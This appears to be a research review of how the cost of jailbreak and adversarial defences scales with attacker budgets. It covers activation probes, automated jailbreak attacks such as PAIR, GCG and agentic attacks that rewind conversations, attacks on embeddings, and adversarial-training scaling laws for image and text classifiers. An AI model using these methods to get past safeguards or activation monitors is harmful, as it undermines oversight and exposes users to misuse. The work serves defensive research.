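# How defence costs grow with attacker budgets: scaling evidence for attacks and defences on model internals

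## Measuring defence cost against attacker budget

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Developers have responded with further defences, some of which work on the model's internals, the numbers the network computes between input and reply. Such a defence takes computation and engineering work, and it makes the model less useful whenever it blocks a harmless user by mistake. Attacks take resources too. When attackers use more, defenders may have to increase their own resources in proportion, faster than that, or hardly at all. Which of these holds determines whether defenders can sustain the defence.

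Researchers usually test a defence by giving an attack a set number of attempts and reporting the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack works within that limit. This rate doesn't show how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With ten attempts allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as many attempts. Classical computer security measures an attacker's effort by the work factor, the amount of computation needed to breach a system.

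The choice of attack matters as much as the attacker's budget. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attacks against Reflection AI's model Beam, using the same 100 harmful hacking goals and keeping the model's defences fixed. In the first attack, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. The second attack uses an agent that can also rewind the conversation, start again, or alter what the target's software tools return. The agent achieved half the goals within 30 queries per goal, while PAIR needed 131, so testing with PAIR alone would have overstated Beam's resistance to the agent more than fourfold. At 256 queries per goal, the agent had achieved 84% of the goals and PAIR 54%. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues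 (2025) argue more generally that experiments at fixed computation support only limited conclusions, since more computation on either side could change the success rate drastically.

Attacker budget is whatever an attacker spends to make an attack succeed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three limits an evaluation should state: the number of queries, the available computation and the time allowed. Ehghaghi and colleagues convert everything into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic unit of computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts expert time. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one technique that works across a range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about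 40 times as much effort on one system as on the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Budgets can also be measured in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, and two of them broke for under $300 each.

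All of these figures describe the attacker's side. A fortyfold rise in the expert effort needed to break a system means the system is sturdier, but we can't work out how defence costs grow with attacker budgets without knowing how much more the developer spent. Davies attributes such gains to engineering investment, and finds that scores on capability tests account for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance. It is still unknown how much resistance a given investment produces.

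### Activations, probes and retraining

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful.

The simplest version fits in a line. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write x_j for the activations of token j at one chosen layer, usually near the middle of the model. A linear probe has a list of weights w of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the result over all n tokens:

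f = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j

Another function maps f plus a constant to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes, for example by stopping the reply. Developers find the weights by training on requests labelled harmful or harmless.

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam has about 350,000 parameters, while the model has hundreds of billions. Probes can also act earlier than filters that see only text, which have to wait for the text to appear. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, notes that the signal exists while the model is still processing its input, so a probe can flag a reply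 before the objectionable part appears.

Other internal defences change the activations. The developer retrains the model so that harmful requests no longer lead to the internal states that produce harmful answers. In latent adversarial training, for example, the developer perturbs the activations rather than the input text and trains the model to behave well anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, draws the same distinction for defenders with full access to a model, between fine-tuning it and monitoring its internal representations while it runs. Fine-tuning takes substantial resources up front and adds very little computation to each later request, but the developer has to repeat it for every new model. Many of the alternatives add more computation to each request because they need extra passes through the model or calls to a second one.

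### What the attacker can reach

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and has at most query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive outputs. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence, as white-box, but an attacker who sees only text can also adapt by watching which prompts get through.

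Attackers on defences that use model internals differ in what they can access. Most users of a hosted service have access only to text. They write prompts, see the replies and refusals, and may practise on a different model that they run themselves. An attacker with the model's parameters can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output or the probe's score. Gradients give the attacker far more information for finding a working prompt, but the attack must still be text. The strongest form of access is to the activations themselves, because the attacker can set them to any values, even values that no prompt could produce.

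Nobody can attack a model's activations directly through a chat window. The attack requires control of the machine that runs the model, and a person with that control can leave the probe out. For a probe in a hosted service, an attack on activations is therefore a worst-case test, which is the main reason NIST gives for studying white-box attacks. The threat is real for a defence trained into a model with downloadable parameters. According to Davies, such open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

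The attacker's access also changes what a budget consists of. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector and an attack on its input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens where they enter the network. The attack took 100 optimisation steps on each of 20 prompts and could move the embeddings by a total distance of at most 0.5. The average detection score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt came near the threshold at zero. The paper's explanation is that the margin far exceeded the permitted distance. The attacker had a budget of both steps and distance, but distance was the limiting factor. Raising the distance limit might therefore have changed the scores much more than adding steps.

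### The curve and its exponent

To relate the two budgets, fix an attack success rate, say 2%. For each amount of defence spending D, find the smallest attacker budget A at which the attack reaches that rate. Then plot A against D with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the points lie on a straight line with slope s, the relation is a power law:

A = c · D^s

The constant c sets the height of the line. The defender needs to know how large D must be to keep attackers with budget A at 2%. Solving for D gives D = (A/c)^(1/s), so defence cost grows as A^m, where m = 1/s is the defence-cost exponent.

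The following figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Each is the factor by which defence spending must grow to keep the success rate unchanged.

| Slope s | Exponent m | Attacker budget grows 10 times | Attacker budget grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | about 3 | 10 |

At a slope of 1, the two sides keep pace. Below 1, the defender falls behind even when it matches every increase by the attacker, and above 1, the defender gains. Howe and colleagues plotted this kind of curve for adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attack has altered, and found slopes below 1. They did not test defences on model internals, but they name latent-space training and circuit breakers, another method that alters internal representations, as candidates for the same analysis. They think latent-space methods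 could shift the slope in the defender's favour because these methods find useful attack examples with less computation.

An exponent means little unless the defence meets the same target at every point on the line. A model that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the cost of safety as the effort needed to reach a fixed target, which includes limits on wrongly refused requests and lost capability. The paper's exponents have the same form as m, but they describe how that effort grows with model size. Fixing the target matters more for probes than for most defences, because lowering a probe's threshold catches more attacks with no extra computation. The only drawback is a higher false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the probe flags.

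Some attacks never reach the chosen rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation these attacks require as infinite, but they stop each attack after ten queries, so the results show only that it would take more than they tried. Canale finds that no tested amount of training achieves some safety targets, and treats each of these cases as a lower bound on the training required. Dropping such cases would be worse, because it would remove the sturdiest defences from the data and tend to make the slope look flatter than it is.

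The curve may not be a straight line. Canale recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring points alongside the overall fit, because extrapolating from the average slope will be misleading if the curve bends at the top of the tested range. The chosen attack success rate can also matter, because a defence may be good at keeping attackers below 2% but bad at stopping them from getting from 2% to 50%.

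### Slopes, plateaus and levels

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this question for armies and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of attack investment A and defence investment D, and measure the balance by dividing D by the smallest A that achieves a given level of success. Some earlier writers had treated this ratio as constant. On that view, if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million must just overcome $2 million. In the notation above, this assumes s = 1. For any other slope, the ratio changes as D^(1−s), so growth on both sides favours the attacker when s is below 1 and the defender when it is above 1.

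In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, both sides search at random for the same N vulnerabilities, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. With N = 10 and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Growing investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender has covered everything, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation. This result depends on the number of flaws being finite. They expect growth to favour the attacker throughout in missile attacks on a ship, where a complete wall of interceptors looks impractical. Possible prompts are so numerous that blocking them one at a time resembles the missile case. A defence on model internals might do better if very many different prompts lead to similar activations,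 but whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

"Saturation" also describes two kinds of plateau in robustness tests, which have opposite consequences for the defender. An attack saturates when a larger budget stops raising its success rate. If that happens below the rate the defender tolerates, the defender can stop spending. Robustness saturates when more defence spending stops raising the budget that attackers need. The slope s then falls towards zero, m grows without limit, and no feasible amount of defence spending brings the attack success rate back to its old level.

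An attack's success rate can level off because the attack method is limited, even when the defences can still be broken. In the tests on Beam, PAIR broke 50% of the goals after 131 queries and only 54% after 256. The agent reached 84% against the same defences, also with 256 queries, so PAIR's plateau reflected the limits of its own method. A claim that attacks level off therefore needs evidence from attackers who were free to change their method.

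The slope shows how quickly attack costs grow with defence spending, but the cost of an attack today also depends on the level of the line. Suppose that spending D on defence forces attackers to spend A, where A = 1,000 · D^0.5 for one invented defence and A = D for another. At D = 100, the first forces attackers to spend 10,000 and the second only 100. The two are equal when D reaches one million, so a defender with less than that to spend is better off with the first, despite its lower slope. The level also matters for deterrence, because Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness is relevant in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth to the attacker. A defender can therefore aim for a minimum attack cost high enough to deter realistic adversaries. That aim is reasonable as long as changes in attackers' budgets and the falling price of computation do not make that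 minimum too low to deter them.

### One-off costs, running costs and costs per target

Defences and attacks can each have one-off or recurring costs. Retraining a model costs T once and protects every later request. Monitoring costs a smaller amount r on every request, most of which are harmless, so n requests cost r · n. An attacker who needs a new prompt for each harmful question bears a new cost each time, while one who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it at almost no further cost.

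Comparisons often mix per-example and total costs. Howe and colleagues, for instance, optimised their gradient attack separately for each input, so their curves compare the attacker's cost for a single example with the defender's total cost for adversarial training. Multiplying the attacker's cost by a fixed number of targets raises the line without changing its slope, but the point at which attack costs more than defence depends on the number of targets assumed.

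Adding T and r · n together is more dangerous because it can also distort the slope, so the two need separate curves. Suppose, again for illustration, that a defender has a fixed cost of 100 units and spends 1 unit on monitoring. Doubling the monitoring raises the total from 101 to 102, about 1%. If attackers then need noticeably more effort, a fit to the total would give a slope about 70 times too steep, making the defence look far more effective than it is.

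Monitoring cost also depends on total traffic, so an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts barely changes it as long as attacks are a small share of requests. But the extra attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success. To lower it again, the defender has to improve the monitor with more training data, a larger probe or more frequent referral of doubtful cases to an expensive second check, and D should count these improvements. Even a light monitor has several kinds of cost. Alfano and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.6% in the model's output speed with 64 simultaneous users, but they ran the probe on an additional graphics processor and set its threshold to flag up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations.

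## Image classifiers: more training against a fixed attack

Researchers have measured how defences improve with added resources for longer on image classifiers than on any other type of model. These networks assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network choose the wrong category. Most measurements since then use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. By convention, the attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly when an attack searches for a damaging change within that limit.

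The attack is also set by convention. The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defences using AutoAttack, which runs four attack methods with preset settings. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and none under attack. A network that Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 reached 44.04% accuracy under attack. The highest accuracy under attack rose to about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023, and has been 73.71% since 2024.

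### The min-max objective

Nearly all of this progress came from adversarial training, which has the following objective:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255

Here x is a picture with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change. The network f has parameters θ, and the loss L is large when the network's answer is wrong. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the training pictures.

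Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random permitted change and computes how the loss responds to each colour value. It then moves every value a small step, typically 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any total change larger than 8/255 back to that limit. Developers commonly run ten such steps for each batch of training pictures.

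These steps account for most of the compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure it in forward passes. One forward pass is the work of running the network once on a picture. Ordinary training takes about three per picture, one to get the answer and two to work out how to adjust the parameters. An attack step takes about two, so ten steps take 20. The attack needs one more pass on the clean picture for reference, and the parameter update takes six because it uses both the clean and the attacked version. The total is 27, nine times as many as ordinary training. By the same count, training against k attack steps takes 2k + 7 forward passes, so doubling the steps to 20 would raise the total to 47.

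### What more computation buys

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested how much computation alone could improve this method. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, training length, loss and number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), and added a million synthetic images in some runs. The computation used for training spanned two orders of magnitude. They fitted a power law to the best network at each level of computation and found that robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise a network from 60% to a little over 61%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

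The exponent comes from a training recipe weaker than the best available. The best network reached 60.14% accuracy, and a reimplementation of a published design reached 59.92%, below its reported 63.58%. Runs with synthetic images also improved faster with added compute than runs without them, which suggests that a shortage of data partly limited the gains from compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested that possibility on a larger scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares synthetic pictures with real ones statistically and would be zero for a perfect match. The generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With P for the number of parameters and S for the number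 of training pictures, their main formula for the loss under attack is:

L = 6.69/P^0.24 + b/S^0.23 + e

b = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

e = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. The third, e, stays the same however much computation the defender uses, but it is larger when the synthetic images are worse. A separate linear fit converts the loss L into accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. With perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation, the loss falls to e = 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%.

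The table applies these published constants to perfect synthetic pictures, dividing the computation between network size and data in the best way.

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 78% |
| 10^24 | 84% |
| 10^27 | 87% |
| 10^30 | 89% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Each thousandfold increase in training compute closes a little more than half of the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. Their own record network took a little over 10^21 FLOPs.

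That network has 366 million parameters, more than any in the scaling runs, and trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, some of them more than once. It raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71%. Some of the study's improvement came from using computation better. According to the formula, one of the two best networks of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its amount of training data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The computation used in past work therefore overstates how much a given level of robustness requires, and a slope drawn through published records would mix the effects of more computation and better recipes.

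The plateau is less certain than the slow growth. Any formula with a constant term e levels off somewhere, and the height depends on the other terms. A more complicated version in the same paper puts the loss floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%. A third fit, a plain power law, has no floor. For images from one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, while under the main formula the loss on those images can never fall below 0.56. All three formulas describe networks trained with far less than 10^25 FLOPs, so the training runs can't show which is right at that scale, and the case for a limit near 90% needs other evidence.

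### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

To look for that support, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their record network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tried to classify the altered versions. The three people then classified the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered pictures, despite having unlimited time. If people would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

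The proposed explanation is that the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. A horse may become what most people would call a dog, while the test still counts only "horse" as correct. The team counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

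Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. These figures imply that about two thirds of the human errors were on invalid pictures, so mislabelling explains most, but not all, of the last 10%. The exclusion rule is partly circular, because the people whose accuracy the study estimates helped decide which pictures to exclude. The sample is also small, with only three colleagues, and all the pictures came from attacks on a single network. Still, some of the altered pictures plainly show a different animal, and more training should not make a network give them their original labels. A target of, say, 95% at this perturbation limit may therefore be unreachable however large the defence budget, because some of the answers scored as correct are wrong.

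### Results since 2024

The 73.71% network was still in first place in a copy of the RobustBench table from April 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* measures something the leaderboard leaves out, the accuracy that robust networks lose on clean pictures, which nobody has attacked. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on clean pictures, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures are 74.87% and 96.08%. Older network designs explain part of the gap, but a gap remains when Bunzel compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. This loss resembles the harmless requests that a language model's safeguards wrongly block, and a defender has to count it alongside computation.

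Newer scaling work has mostly turned to other settings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used no knowledge of the model and could be plainly visible, such as geometric patterns laid over the image. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times the training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times the parameters, though these effects overlap because larger models tended to have more data. Both trends are logarithmic, so each further reduction of the same size requires another tenfold increase. Data curation also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data.

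In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), who include some of the team behind the 2024 record, call scaling existing adversarial training highly inefficient. They study extra computation when the model is used, in models that take both images and text. The extra computation helped against strong attacks only when the model already had some robustness from training, so it complements that training but doesn't replace it.

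In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation for why adversarial examples are so hard to eliminate. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and counted the independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The "cats" varied in about 3,060 directions for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, while real photographs varied in about 10. If the pictures a network classifies as cats extend through almost the whole space of pictures, then any photograph of a dog has one close by. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell. This is a correlation, since nobody had trained the networks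 to reduce that number, but it suggests that even the most robust networks are still far from solving the problem.

### One attack, one point on the attacker's axis

A defence's measured robustness can fall under a better-chosen attack even when the defence stays the same. The second entry in the leaderboard, Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024), takes a finished network and adds an operation that flattens small variations in its internal features. This raised the 73.71% network's robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, RobustBench also lists a result of 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score, under an attack that takes the added operation into account when it computes gradients. Another defence on the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators also tested it on altered pictures made by attacking the network from which it was derived.

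Adversarially trained networks without such additions seem steadier. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy is only about one point higher under a simple 40-step attack than under AutoAttack, so a more elaborate search within the same limit lowers accuracy only slightly. But this compares only two attacks, and neither they nor Debenedetti and colleagues raised the attacker's budget systematically. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the number of attack steps only in training, and tested every network with the same AutoAttack at 8/255.

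The image experiments therefore measure robust accuracy as defence compute grows against a fixed attack, and the gains shrink quickly. They give no defence-cost exponent, since that would also require raising the attacker's budget, through more attack steps or a wider perturbation limit. These two methods might give very different exponents, because extra steps only search the permitted changes more thoroughly, while a wider limit permits new changes and eventually makes more of the images invalid. Howe and colleagues read the image studies as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution, and they increased compute for both attack and defence in their experiments with language models.

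## Language models: adversarial training against a growing attack

Howe and colleagues gave language models increasing amounts of adversarial training and attacked the intermediate versions with increasing amounts of computation. For each version, they worked out how much computation the attacker needed to reach a fixed success rate. This experiment comes closer than any other to measuring the defence-cost exponent directly, but it covers only one defence, training on altered text, and only models that sort text into two classes.

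### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of ten open language models that were all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of general text, so they differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that assigns one of two labels. This produced classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each classifier for three passes over 20,000 examples of its task. They also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family with fewer sizes and a less well documented training history.

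There were six classification tasks:

- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless (two tasks): which of two chatbot conversations is better in that respect?
- PasswordMatch: are two passwords the same?
- WordLength: is the first of two words longer than the second?

Before any attack, the Pythia models were at least 98% accurate on Spam and PasswordMatch, but only about 60% to 70% on Helpful and Harmless. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters received harmful questions. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model had answered a question it had previously refused.

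On the classification tasks, the attack success rate is the share of examples that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. All three attacks add a short string of tokens, normally at the end of the text. GCG, the strongest, uses gradients to choose and improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens without gradients, and RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works.

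In the image experiments, some attacks changed what the picture showed, so the model's "wrong" answer was arguably right. This is less of a problem in the language model experiments. The PasswordMatch and WordLength prompts include an instruction to ignore everything after the input, so an added string can't change the correct answer. For the other classification tasks, the team checked a random sample by hand.

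### Model size and attack compute before adversarial training

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength model size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on Harmless but not on Spam. Refusal was the only task on which every increase in size made the models harder to attack, probably because the chat models used for it had already received safety training.

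Attack compute had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues measured it as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model under attack. For Pythia, the cost of one attack step and the cost of pretraining both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a given number of steps is the same share at every size. With ρ for the attack success rate and κ for attack compute, the results lie close to a straight line:

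log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, which ten times the compute multiplies by 10^a. In Howe and colleagues' plots for Spam, a is roughly 1 to 1.8 for GCG, depending on the model, so ten times the compute would raise a 2% success rate to between 17% and 56%. For RandomToken, a is only about 0.15 to 0.3, and the same increase would raise 2% to 3% or 4%. The formula has no ceiling below 100%, so these attacks show no sign of a plateau that would let a defender stop spending.

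A larger model could still help the defender by reducing *a*, because extra compute would then gain the attacker less. However, any protection from size alone depends heavily on the task. For every tenfold increase in parameters, *a* fell by about 0.42 on film reviews and 0.33 on Helpful. Size accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in *a* on both tasks, but less than 10% on Spam, PasswordMatch and WordLength.

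### The training loop

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained these classifiers in rounds. In each round, they ran GCG against the current model on 200 training examples and added the altered examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest from the original 20,000. Gleave (2024) explains in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, that without the unaltered examples the model would forget its original task.

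The first round used 200 attacked and 800 clean examples. The attacked share rose to 80% in the fourth round and stayed there. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the selection favoured recent ones and those the model did worst on.

The attack also grew stronger during training, from 8 GCG steps at the start to 64 at the end. With a fixed number of steps, it would almost never have succeeded in later rounds, because the model had become too robust. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds, models with about a billion parameters for 8, and the largest for 5, to keep total compute similar across sizes.

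A defender using this method also has to spend compute on generating attacks. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step, so attacking 200 examples for 64 steps means testing about 1.6 million candidates to prepare one round of training on 1,000 examples. Finding useful attacks more efficiently, such as by searching among activations, could therefore considerably reduce the compute the defender needs.

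On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as many as any attack used in training. Further rounds reduced the rate to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

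On Spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust. But they were less compute-efficient. They needed more FLOPs in total because each example took so much more computation to process. A larger model therefore helps a developer who is short of attacked examples, but not one who is short of computation.

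### The 2% curves

To compare the two budgets, Howe and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every round of training. They attacked saved copies with GCG on 500 test examples and estimated how many steps it took to reach a 2% attack success rate. The attacker's budget is the number of FLOPs needed to run that many steps on one example. The defender's budget is all the computation used for adversarial training up to the round in which the copy was saved, including the search for attacked examples. Plotting the two budgets against each other gives one point per copy and one curve per model size.

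On Spam, the plotted defence budgets range from about 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute. The budgets for attacking one example range from about a hundred-millionth to a millionth of pretraining compute. Every curve has a slope below 1 on logarithmic scales, so doubling adversarial training compute forces the attacker to use more compute, but less than twice as much.

The defence-cost exponent m, which is 1 divided by the slope, is therefore above 1, so defence cost has to rise faster than the attacker's budget. With a slope of 0.8, for example, defence cost would have to rise about 18-fold if the attacker's budget grew tenfold, and about 316-fold if it grew 100-fold.

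The value of 0.8 is illustrative, because Howe and colleagues published the curves without numerical slopes. The curves show that m is above 1 for this defence, but not by how much. In the earlier talk, Gleave, a co-author of the study, described the relation as proportional: doubling the training doubles the compute the attacker needs. The slopes may therefore be fairly close to 1, although the published paper clearly puts them below 1.

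The slopes are also uncertain because a 2% success rate on 500 examples is only about ten successes, so a few examples can move a point noticeably. If an attack does not reach 2% within the steps tested, the procedure returns no value, so the most robust copies drop out of the data and the slope tends to look too flat. The true exponent could be somewhat lower than the curves suggest.

Gleave also notes that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack to begin with, and calls the balance "very offense dominated". However, the attacker's figure is for a single email, and an attacker with thousands of emails has to spend that compute on each one unless the same string works on many of them. Howe and colleagues did not test such reusable strings.

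### Attacks that differ from the training attack

These curves describe a defender who trained against the same kind of attack that the attacker uses, but real attackers can choose a different kind. Howe and colleagues therefore took models trained against GCG strings at the end of the text and tested them on several attacks that were not part of their training.

The training carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack. Models of all sizes became more robust to it as training continued, with no plateau in the range tested. Training against a weak attack gave much less protection from a strong one. After training against random tokens, GCG's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple rule from random strings, to give less weight to odd endings, which the larger models had already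 learned.

Moving the adversarial string within the text had a larger effect than changing how the attacker found it. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training continued, or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was robust to the new position on Spam but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

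None of the models tested, which had up to 2.6 billion parameters, reliably withstood the attack when the tokens came at the very start of the text. The team ran this experiment only once because it takes a lot of compute. An attack at the end of a text can reuse the model's computation for everything before it, while a change at the start forces the model to process the whole text again. Attacking at the start therefore takes more compute, but by a fixed factor that does not increase with more training against attacks at the end.

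The slopes of the 2% curves were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. If the robustness does not carry over at all, the slope is close to zero, and more training of this kind does not keep the attack success rate down. The defender then has to include the new attack in training, and the compute needed to cover many kinds of attack may grow quite differently from the compute needed to resist more steps of one. Howe and colleagues did not measure the compute needed for this broader training. Their exponent is therefore closer to a best case, in which the defender has trained against the attack that is used.

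### Defence compute and model size

Canale used the same data to estimate how much more adversarial training a larger model needs to resist the same attack. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the plan and the code before looking at the outcomes. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size on Spam. To meet the target, a model must hold the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to at most 10% at two tested copies in a row. Its accuracy on unaltered text must also stay within two percentage points of where it started.

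All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needed about four times the defence compute. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows in proportion to N, so defence compute as a share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

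The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, while the computation needed to process each example rose roughly in proportion to N. Total computation should therefore grow as about N^0.58, close to the measured exponent of 0.60.

Other tasks gave similar or lower exponents.

| Task | Exponent in model size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
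| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The exponent for Spam also stayed below 1 when the target or the strength of the test attack changed. It was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. No model trained against random tokens met the target against GCG, and the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so an exponent could not be estimated for that training method.

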